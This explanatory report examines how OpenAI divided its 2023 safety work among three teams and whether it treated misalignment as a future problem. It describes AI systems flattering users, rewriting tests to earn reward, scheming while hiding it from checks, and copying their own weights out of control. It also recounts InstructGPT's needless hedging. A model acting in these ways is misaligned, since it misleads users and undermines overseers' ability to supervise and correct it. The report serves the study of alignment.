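# Misalignment as a future-superintelligence problem in OpenAI's 2023 safety structure

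## How did OpenAI divide its safety work in 2023?

In 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reorganised its AI safety work around three teams. Safety Systems handled the safety of models already in use, Preparedness assessed the catastrophic risks of the most capable new models, and Superalignment worked on controlling future AI far more intelligent than any human. "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI used the word only in the name of the team working on future AI, although the models behind ChatGPT already had alignment problems.

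### Misalignment and misuse

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, without anyone directing it to. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her plan for a café is financially sound. It isn't, but the chatbot calls the plan excellent because its training rewarded warm answers more than discouraging ones. She had asked for an honest opinion, and the developer intended the chatbot to give one.

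Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad purpose. A scammer might use the same chatbot to write an email that appears to come from the victim's bank. The system does exactly what its user asks, but the request itself is harmful. A company can fight misuse by training its models to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type and closing the accounts of people who abuse the service. These measures don't help the café owner, whose request was innocent.

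Her problem stems from how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score well with that second model. The method works well for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. But it trains the chatbot to give answers that raters prefer, and raters can overlook a mistake or enjoy a compliment.

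One result is sycophancy, in which the model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. It may endorse a mistaken belief or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. A broader fault is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training reward without doing the intended task. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model may learn to rewrite the tests, which raises its score even though the program still doesn't work.

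A scheming model covertly pursues its own aim while appearing to comply. Anyone can catch a sycophantic answer by checking it against the facts, but a scheming model would behave well whenever it expected a check, so good test results would no longer be good evidence of how it behaves unchecked. In 2023 researchers discussed scheming mostly as a danger of later, more capable systems, whereas ChatGPT users could already encounter sycophancy.

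### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview later that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). They used "superintelligence" rather than the more usual "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work) to stress that they meant a much higher level of capability.

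Sutskever and Leike concluded that existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. RLHF depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, and people will not reliably be able to do that for a machine much smarter than they are. They added in a footnote that other assumptions might fail too, including the assumption that models cannot "successfully detect and undermine supervision during training". Such behavior is close to what researchers now call scheming.

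The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Training such a system would require feedback on tasks too hard for people to evaluate. The team proposed to address this with scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, and with research into how models generalise from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. To check the result, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The team expected to do much of this work on existing models, although it was concerned with future systems.

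In July 2023, OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. The promise did not include computing power it might buy later. Leike wrote on Twitter that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). These researchers had therefore worked on alignment at OpenAI before the company split the work by type of model.

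OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work to improve "current models like ChatGPT" and to reduce misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. AIwire reported the opposite, that the new team's own work would revolve around making current models safer.

### The end of trust and safety, and the start of Preparedness

On 21 July, sixteen days after the launch, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, announced that he was leaving and cited the strain of the job on his family life. His team did a different kind of safety work. Trust and safety departments try to keep hate speech, misinformation and other harmful content off a company's platform. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took direct charge of the team, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023).

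In December, the news item *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI had given up searching for a successor to Willner and was replacing his division with Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment. The report can be only partly right about the replacement, because Superalignment already existed when Willner resigned and drew on alignment researchers. Safety Systems, which was responsible for released products, probably took over more of the division's role.

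OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, as part of its contribution to the AI Safety Summit that the British government was about to host. A companion paper, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, is dated 26 October 2023. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. It covered "frontier" models, meaning models more capable than the most advanced ones then in existence, from those OpenAI would build in the near future up to AGI. OpenAI gave the team four kinds of catastrophic risk to track: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of a model to copy itself and keep going without human help. Unlike with Superalignment, OpenAI did not say how much computing power the team would get. It also launched a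 public contest, with prizes of $25,000 in credits for ideas on preventing "catastrophic misuse".

By 6 December, when Madry described the work to a US Senate forum in the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), the last of the four risks had become "model autonomy", and the team also had to look for dangers that nobody had yet thought of. Twelve days later the company published its rules for this work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Preparedness was to score each frontier model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, both before and after the company applied its safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing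 one only if it scored high or lower. The team reported to a new advisory group drawn from across the company. Management made the decisions, and the board of directors could reverse them.

These scores measure what a model can do. A high score for autonomy would mean that a model could carry out difficult, open-ended AI research tasks, whether or not it tended to act against its developers' wishes. As for that tendency, OpenAI wrote that Preparedness would "work with Superalignment on tracking emergent misalignment risks", a line that SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) quoted the same day.

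### Safety Systems and the three-team picture

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published a chart, which the technology site The Decoder reproduced, dividing safety work among three teams. Safety Systems was responsible for current models, Preparedness for frontier models and Superalignment for superintelligent models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* described a similar division, giving GPT-4 as an example of a current product and calling the systems that concerned Superalignment "hypothetical". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) liked the distinction. He took the chart to show separate tasks in order of time, and thought that what works best on an earlier problem would probably fail on a later one.

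Safety Systems is the hardest of the teams to date and describe. Its founding date is uncertain, but it was at work by early December 2023, when Madry mentioned it in a talk. OpenAI (2024) listed Lilian Weng as its head in May 2024, and she may already have held the post for some time. Accounts of the team's work also differ. McKay, in *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, described it as addressing the misuse of current models. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a newsletter article, described a broader role that included protecting users' privacy and stopping models from providing false information.

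OpenAI's own description of Safety Systems was wider still. In a job advertisement, *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, it said the team was responsible for the safety, robustness and reliability of its models in the real world, and presented this as building on many years of "practical alignment work". On that description, Safety Systems was responsible for the flattering chatbot. However, the advertisement is undated, so it is weak evidence for what the team took on in its first months.

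In his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), Madry instead divided the teams by who does the harm. He said Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment about "bad AIs doing bad things to people", and his own team about bad people doing bad things with AI more generally. In this report's terms, Superalignment dealt with misalignment and the other two teams with misuse.

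Sorting by type of model and sorting by culprit usually give the same result. Either way, a swindler using GPT-4 falls to Safety Systems and a rogue superintelligence to Superalignment. The results differ for the café owner's chatbot, which falls to Safety Systems by type of model, because it is a released product, but to Superalignment by culprit, because no bad person is involved. Yet OpenAI had set Superalignment apart from the work on current models. Madry was giving a short and rather jocular talk, and his summary may not have determined how the teams worked day to day. Still, he ran one of the three teams, and his summary had no obvious place for misalignment in a product already on sale.

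OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, the month both of the team's leaders left, and spread its work among other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The Next Web reported that OpenAI merged its safety teams with its research organisation in 2026, though the company denied having disbanded Preparedness.

### Two rival claims

Judgements of how OpenAI divided its safety work in 2023 usually assume that the company treated misalignment as a future problem. That assumption needs checking against what the company said, what its teams worked on, and how much staff and computing power they received, and the answer may differ between them. If the assumption holds, there are two opposed accounts of what followed from it.

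One interpretation is that the division protected long-term research. Work on superintelligence earns no revenue and resolves no customer complaints, so a company in a hurry to release products will keep reassigning the researchers who do it unless they have their own team, leaders and computing power. The other interpretation is that the division drew effort away from alignment failures already visible in released models. On this view, OpenAI assigned most of its alignment specialists to future systems and left current failures, such as the chatbot's praise for the café plan, to colleagues who worked mainly on misuse.

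## Did the 2023 documents assign misalignment to the future?

In 2023 OpenAI came to use "alignment" mostly for systems that did not yet exist, although it planned to do much of the research on existing ones. Before July of that year, it still applied the word to its own products.

### Alignment before Superalignment

OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research* in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. In it, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described a single research programme that covered both alignment problems in OpenAI's most capable systems and problems they expected to meet on the way to AGI. OpenAI was already offering customers InstructGPT, a set of models made by training GPT-3 with RLHF to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of a model a hundred times larger, but the researchers called it "quite far from fully aligned". It sometimes failed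 to follow simple instructions, said untrue things, complied with harmful requests and gave biased or toxic answers.

OpenAI's researchers did distinguish present alignment problems from future ones. They wrote that aligning AGI "likely involves solving very different problems than aligning today's AI systems". Deployed models were the easier case because people could still judge most of the work that customers wanted. On harder work, models "might learn to tell our human evaluators what they want to hear". In 2022 the researchers discussed this behavior, known as sycophancy, as something to expect from more capable models. Still, they thought the transition from current problems to future ones would be "somewhat continuous", and they valued paying customers as a test of whether their methods worked.

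OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* discusses the short term and the long term separately. In the short-term part, OpenAI said it was making "increasingly aligned and steerable models" and gave the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example. The word "misaligned" occurs only in the long-term part, in a warning that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do the world grievous harm. This is thin evidence that OpenAI assigned misalignment to the future, because it rests on one word in a general essay, and OpenAI also said in the short-term part that it would need tests to show when its current alignment techniques were failing.

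The distinction between present and future alignment was therefore nearly a year old when OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023. The announcement introduced a team whose scope followed that distinction.

### The July 2023 announcement

When OpenAI announced the team, Leike and Sutskever described the company's existing work on ChatGPT as work on "safety". Their list of the "other risks from AI" that OpenAI was already tackling omits misalignment, presumably because the new team had just taken it on. But that team's subject was the misalignment of superintelligence, so the announcement had no term for misalignment in ChatGPT. The announcement also listed bias among the other risks, although in 2022 Leike and his colleagues had cited it as a sign that InstructGPT was not fully aligned.

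The passage doesn't rule out work on present misalignment. Its list ends with "and others", and "safety" is broad enough to cover a chatbot that flatters its users. Leike and Sutskever also counted RLHF among OpenAI's "current techniques for aligning AI", so they evidently thought current models needed aligning. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* did accuse companies like OpenAI of directing public attention to hypothetical risks and so pushing regulation off "to the horizon", but its complaint was more about lawmakers than about the alignment of ChatGPT.

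The wording reflected a belief that people could still judge ChatGPT's answers well enough for RLHF to work. About two weeks after the announcement, Leike told Rob Wiblin in an interview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that this was "definitely true today, or let's say for the most part", because ChatGPT's tasks were not very complex. If he was right, alignment becomes hard only when models grow too capable for people to supervise.

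Yet Leike also described a flaw that did not depend on smarter models. He told AXRP that people rank an answer higher when it sounds true to them, so RLHF amounts to "training a model to tell you what you want to hear". In 2022 he and his colleagues had said that models might learn to do this, but now he described it as a property of the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. He raised it as an obstacle to his team's research into what a model really believes, not as a fault to correct in the product.

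Leike's account to AXRP suggests that the transfer of most of the old alignment team is weaker evidence than it first appears that OpenAI had come to treat alignment as a future problem. He said the team had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on OpenAI's most capable models and spent much of its effort on GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT's success, improving RLHF and polishing the product became too big a job for the alignment team, so other teams took over the practical work. Leike estimated that more than a hundred people, and possibly hundreds, were doing that work. The scalable half became Superalignment, with about twenty people.

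OpenAI had clearly not stopped aligning its products. But the hundred or more people Leike mentioned were also making ChatGPT "into a really nice product", and he does not distinguish those who looked for misalignment from those who made the chatbot more pleasant to use. The two aims can conflict, since a chatbot that praises a bad café plan is pleasant to use but misaligned. OpenAI still used the old label in a later safety update, which gave investment in "practical alignment" as one reason its models had become safer.

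Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, was not consistent about what work on present models involved. When Wiblin asked what would happen to OpenAI's existing alignment and safety work, he gave two examples, fixing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse) and finding automatic ways to monitor for abuse. Both are mainly defences against misuse, and he did not mention models that go wrong by themselves. He then said his own team would solve "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

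When AXRP asked what research by others would help his team, Leike gave a fuller list, which included making "today's models more aligned" and curing hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. So he recognised misalignment in current models but considered it work for others. He also said that the name "Superalignment" was meant to describe the team's focus, not to imply that other work didn't matter. The two spoken answers may differ only because the hosts phrased the question differently. In both, however, he placed the alignment of released models outside the work of the team that had taken over the alignment name.

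### The four risk categories of December 2023

OpenAI used similar language when it introduced Preparedness in October. In its update for the British summit, OpenAI wrote that "beyond the challenge of aligning superintelligence" severe risks might come from "potential misuse of increasingly capable frontier models". This sentence linked alignment only to superintelligence and frontier models only to misuse, so it left out misaligned frontier models. But in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the post that launched the team, OpenAI promised to take seriously "the full spectrum of safety risks", from existing systems to superintelligence.

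The Preparedness Framework that followed in December graded models in four categories, and misalignment was not one of them. Two of the categories mostly concerned how a model could help someone with bad intentions. The cybersecurity category covered using a model to break into computer systems. OpenAI would rate a model critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats covered a model's help in creating weapons of these kinds, and a model would count as critical if it enabled anyone to make a known one.

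The persuasion category covered a model's ability to change what people believe or do. At the critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI put its tests for deception in this category and gave examples in a sample scorecard, which contained no real results. Testers would check whether a model could write a phishing email that got employees to hand over their passwords. They would also instruct ChatGPT to hide a backdoor in some code and see whether any employee ran it. These tests treat deception as a skill that a swindler could use. Leike, by contrast, was concerned about a model that deceives its own developers about what it is trying to do. The test closest to that concern was whether a model could talk employees into copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new location.

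Model autonomy came closest to misalignment, but even here OpenAI began with misuse. It wrote that autonomy "enables actors to run scaled misuse" that can adapt and resist being shut down. It then added that a model also needs autonomy to self-exfiltrate (copy itself out of its developer's control), improve itself and acquire resources. A model that could self-exfiltrate past the security of the time would count as critical. In one sample test, the model tried to get through the defences around its own weights. Another tested reward hacking, and the hypothetical model had a "0% success rate". A success rate measures reward hacking as a skill, but for users of a deployed model it matters more whether the model does it unasked.

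In July 2023, Leike told the AXRP podcast that the dangers he found most worrying "from a misalignment perspective" were systematic lies and deception, and self-exfiltration. Five months later, OpenAI's framework included both, the first under persuasion and the second under autonomy. OpenAI still had misalignment in mind, and had turned these two dangers into abilities that a tester could measure.

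There is a good argument for testing a model's skills rather than its intentions. OpenAI described its categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A model that lacks the skill to escape will not escape, whatever it is trying to do, so one test of that skill protects against both a thief who directs the model and a model that acts alone. Skill is also easier to test than intention. Leike told Wiblin that a model that truly wants to help and one that is only pretending "look exactly the same when we're looking".

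The argument holds only while models fail the tests. Once a model can escape, its developers need to know whether it would. OpenAI covered this case in one sentence, writing that to protect against critical risk it would need "dependable evidence" that a model was "sufficiently aligned" not to begin tasks at that level of danger unless explicitly told to. The framework set no such condition for models with lower scores. OpenAI could therefore release a model with a medium autonomy score, or keep developing one with a high score, without any evidence about its alignment. thezvi thought the thresholds for critical autonomy were far too high. He called each of them a "five-alarm fire" and wanted OpenAI to stop before a model could reach them. If he was right, OpenAI's demand for evidence of alignment would also come too late.

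The framework dealt only with catastrophes, so it did not mention everyday flattery. Its description of OpenAI's wider safety work is more revealing. The company listed "mitigating bias, hallucination, and misuse" as one effort and improving its alignment methods as another. In 2022 untruthful and biased answers had counted as evidence that a product was not fully aligned. By the end of 2023 OpenAI was grouping them with misuse, and it linked the word "alignment" to the Superalignment announcement, which concerned superintelligence. The framework stayed in beta until OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* in April 2025.

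### Aligning the next model

The research plans suggest otherwise. In July OpenAI wrote that it could use "today's models to study many of these problems empirically", and Leike described some of the experiments in interviews. In one set, on generalisation, researchers would sort questions into easy ones, which a small model answers correctly, and hard ones, which it doesn't. They would then train a large model on only the easy questions and test it on the hard ones. Or they would train it on the small model's answers, which are often wrong, as a stand-in for supervision by people less clever than the machine. Leike told Wiblin that he hoped to apply any successful techniques to GPT-4 and the real tasks of ChatGPT.

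Some of the questions were about ChatGPT itself. Leike wanted to know why its training to refuse criminal requests failed when a user framed the request as role play. He also wanted to look inside the reward model, a second model whose scores OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. "What is it actually paying attention to?" he asked Wiblin, and said OpenAI knew almost nothing about this. Finding out what the reward model rewards would be a direct way to learn why a chatbot flatters its users.

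The team also aimed to be useful sooner than its name suggests. Leike told AXRP that one could say the team was not trying to solve today's problems, but that if it did its job well, its methods should help to align GPT-5. AIwire reported that when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how the team would notice it was failing, Leike again named the alignment of GPT-5 as one of the signs. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time, so he was proposing to judge the team partly by the company's next model.

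Leike gave Wiblin his full reasoning. He did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and he thought that perhaps nobody alive could work it out, but he said this was "not the problem that we fundamentally need to solve". The easier problem was to align the next generation, which he called "GPT-N+1". If people could do that, a model as capable as them should be able to do it too. Once aligned, that model could align its successor, which could align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. At every step, the researchers would need to be confident that the new model was aligned enough to trust with alignment research.

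The announcement is consistent with this. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had chosen "the more difficult target" because it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, so superintelligence was a standard of difficulty as well as a forecast. Leike and Sutskever also expected "many teams to contribute", including by deploying new methods. Leike told Wiblin that the promised computing power was for the problem and not necessarily for his own team, since another team might be better at running a method at scale. In a later essay, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI described a "continuous world" in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and Leike's chain of models already depended on something like this.

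But the next model is still not the current one, and the team's methods did not need to suit a chatbot. Leike said on AXRP that the team was trying to align an automated researcher, not a model for every kind of task, so it was less worried about the "alignment tax", the usefulness a model loses when it is made safer. A chatbot that becomes much less useful loses customers to its rivals, but an automated researcher has no customers, so OpenAI could accept a slower or clumsier one as long as it was trustworthy. A method might therefore meet Superalignment's standards and still reduce usefulness too much for ChatGPT.

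### How far the claim holds

The claim that OpenAI treated misalignment as a future problem is largely right about the company's wording. OpenAI had believed since at least 2022 that the hardest alignment problems lay ahead, but that year it also called its own product poorly aligned and explained why. It made no comparable admission in the 2023 announcement and framework. The plainest acknowledgements came from Leike in conversation, and he was talking about work he had left to others.

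The claim that the 2023 documents assigned misalignment to the future is mostly wrong as a description of the planned work. Superalignment meant to experiment on GPT-4 and show that its methods worked on GPT-5, while far more people kept using RLHF to shape ChatGPT. The team put off correcting the faults of released models, but not studying them.

The plan's weak point was that OpenAI did not assign a team, in either the July announcement or the December framework, to find and correct misalignment in models already on sale. The people who trained ChatGPT could do this work, and Safety Systems could claim it as part of making models reliable. But under these documents, no team was specifically responsible for objecting if ChatGPT became more flattering because users liked it that way.

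## What are the arguments for and against a team aimed at superintelligence?

A supporter of OpenAI's 2023 plan could accept that it left nobody clearly in charge of misalignment in deployed models, but still argue that it was right because the hardest part of alignment lay ahead and only a separate team would do it. A critic could reply that a team set apart from current models would neglect the best evidence available, and that users would suffer in the meantime.

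### When people can't check the work

OpenAI's main reason for the new team was that people can't reliably supervise a machine much smarter than they are. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with the Superalignment team, gave an example in the *Superalignment* section of *Situational Awareness*, where an AI system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater couldn't tell whether the code contains a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. She therefore couldn't reward safe code or penalise dangerous code, and her ratings would no longer teach the system to avoid backdoors. If the program with the backdoor also ran faster, she might well prefer it.

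Better raters help for a while. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI companies already paid software engineers to rate ChatGPT's code, and that pay for the hardest questions had reached about $100 an hour. Leike was optimistic partly because judging work is usually easier than doing it. In *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe*, he pointed out that a shopper can pick a good smartphone without being able to build one. Aschenbrenner agreed up to a point, but noted that GPT-3 could not reliably have caught GPT-4 misbehaving, even though judging would have been the easier job.

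A rapid jump to superintelligence could leave developers no chance to learn from small failures. A chatbot that says something rude does little damage, and its developers can correct it. Aschenbrenner feared that AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year, in which case the first serious alignment failure anyone noticed could already be a catastrophe. If he is right, someone has to work on the problem before it appears.

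The best reply is that supervision fails gradually. Raters already overlook mistakes and reward flattery, and Aschenbrenner himself thought companies were starting to meet "early versions" of the problem in 2024. This suggests that OpenAI needed better supervision but could have looked for it by working on ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had defended that approach in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They wrote that improving current systems gives researchers clear feedback on what works, which they considered essential. They also admitted that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. A year later Leike, one of the project's two leaders, was leading a team to work on those problems.

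### What customers already pay for

The InstructGPT results suggest why a company might leave current models to its product teams. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare answers to requests from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

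This improvement took little computing power. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that putting extra money into aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

A company has a commercial reason to do work that improves its product so much for so little, but no customer pays for a way to supervise a machine that doesn't exist yet. Far more people were already shaping ChatGPT than working on Leike's Superalignment team, so one more researcher would probably have made a bigger difference on that team.

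But customers pay only for improvements they notice and like. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain return to normal. In tasks where it had to stick to a given text, it invented facts about half as often as GPT-3, but still did so 21% of the time. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues warned too that the business buying a model and the person using it may want different things. A business might want its users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, whether or not this is good for them.

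Commercial pressure therefore works well against rude or useless answers but poorly against sycophancy. The woman with the bad café plan may be a satisfied customer until the café fails. Some of the neglected alignment work was about the future, but some concerned faults in deployed models that users enjoyed.

### Protecting slow research

Even if the most neglected work was on future systems, OpenAI could have given it to a team that also worked on ChatGPT. Research on how companies divide their effort between old and new business offers a reason to use a separate team. The classic account, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), distinguishes exploitation, or getting better at what an organisation already does, from exploration, or looking for something new. Both are necessary, but they compete for the same money and staff.

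Exploration tends to lose this competition because its rewards are less certain and take longer to arrive. Each success at familiar work also makes people better at it, which makes further success more likely and exploration even less attractive. An engineer who fixes a fault in ChatGPT may know within a week whether complaints have fallen, whereas a researcher looking for a way to detect scheming may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good. The research can stall without any manager deciding against it if something else is more urgent every week.

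*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) examines which company structures prevent this. It covers 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. Fifteen took place in separate units that had their own staff and working culture but close ties to senior management, and more than 90% of these succeeded. Seven stayed inside the company's ordinary departments, and about a quarter of those succeeded. All nine attempts by teams drawn from several departments failed, as did all four by independent units with no real support from management.

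Separation alone was not enough for the newspaper USA Today, which set up its online service in 1995 as an independent operation on a different floor. The paper's other executives saw the service as a rival and withheld resources, so it ran short of cash and began to lose talented staff. In 2000 the publisher kept the units separate but made their heads work closely together and meet daily to share stories. According to O'Reilly and Tushman, the paper then built a strong online business.

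Other research supports separate units with close links. *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* (Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues, 2009) analysed data from 230 organisations and found that separate units helped a firm to explore and exploit at the same time, but that the benefit came through formal links between departments and a senior team that worked well together. March had found something similar in a computer simulation in which members of an organisation learned its beliefs while the organisation learned from its best-informed members. The organisation's beliefs became most accurate when it learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt them. A research team that resists the habits of the product business may be useful in the same way, if the company listens to it.

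On paper, Superalignment resembled the successful units. OpenAI's chief scientist co-led it, and the company had promised the team a share of its computing power.

This comparison may not hold for OpenAI's team. O'Reilly and Tushman found one exception to their rule. Ordinary departments did as well as separate units when an innovation was meant to replace an existing product directly. OpenAI's researchers may have been developing such a replacement. Aschenbrenner described the goal of superalignment research as finding a successor to RLHF, which the company already used, and Leike hoped to use his team's methods on GPT-5.

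The wider evidence is also mixed for OpenAI, a high-technology company that sells a service. *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations. It found that separation helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology settings, but that service firms benefited from avoiding it.

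O'Reilly and Tushman's success rate also looks too high to generalise. Junni and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (2013), found weaknesses in the methods of earlier research, and stronger effects in studies that measured performance by people's perceptions of it. According to *Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019), the meta-analysis put the overall correlation between ambidexterity and performance at only 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. That figure measures whether firms that balance old and new business perform better, so it doesn't directly contradict O'Reilly and Tushman's comparison of team structures. But their sample of 35 commercial projects was small and included no safety research, which can't be judged by sales. The organisational research gives moderate support to a separate team with strong links to the rest of the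 company, and almost none to an isolated one.

### Four ways a separate team could do harm

A team aimed at superintelligence could harm work on deployed models in four ways. It could take attention away from them and encourage staff to treat misalignment as a product-quality problem to patch and forget. It could also leave nobody responsible for misalignment in current models and cut alignment researchers off from evidence about how people use those models. Each problem has a different remedy, and only some involve giving up the team.

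### Competition for attention

In 2023 many critics objected to talk of AI catastrophe in general. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that the risks of AI were "real and here now" and warned against presenting science fiction as science. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed existing harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. They accused corporate laboratories of using imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build one and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

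*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published by fast.ai, questioned whether industry leaders believed their own warnings. It argued that if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Asked a similar question, Leike said that OpenAI could stop training more capable models, but its competitors and new start-ups might carry on. He wanted to solve alignment even if the world got no extra time.

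Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied to the Nature editorial. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be so disastrous that, in his view, those who dismiss it have to meet a much higher standard of proof than those who raise it. He saw no need to choose between present and future risks, since good regulation would have to deal with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted to discuss both, and suggested that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction.

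Price makes the stronger case on whether to take catastrophic risks seriously. But his principle doesn't settle how many people should work on them, and he acknowledged that time and money are limited. The critics were mostly worried about discrimination, misuse and working conditions. Few of their examples were cases of misalignment, so a company could have accepted all their criticism and still ignored a sycophantic chatbot.

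Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 in the United States in February 2024, 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain that May, and 4,800 in the United States in June. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

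The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The corresponding rise in the third was 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

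One result did suggest that existential headlines distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered ratings of how much impact immediate harms would have by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop and found a rise of 0.11 points, which was also not significant. Throughout, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

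Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her claim is about public debate, where a newspaper reader can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias. But researchers' working hours are fixed, at least in the short run, so someone who spends March on the supervision of superintelligence can't spend the same month finding out why ChatGPT flatters people. The experiments can't show how a company divides its staff or computing power, and they didn't cover sycophancy.

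The best reply to the worry about staff is that a new team can bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. Hiring them to work on superintelligence takes no one away from work on ChatGPT. OpenAI aimed its recruitment partly at machine learning experts with no experience in alignment, and Leike said that interest from other machine learning researchers had grown a lot in the previous six months. The reply is weaker for the existing alignment researchers who moved to the new team, since they could have continued to work on both ChatGPT and superintelligence.

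### Patching faults instead of studying them

A fault that a product team sees as a bug can be evidence to an alignment researcher. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this by telling raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which probably taught the reward model to favour hedging even when the answer was obvious.

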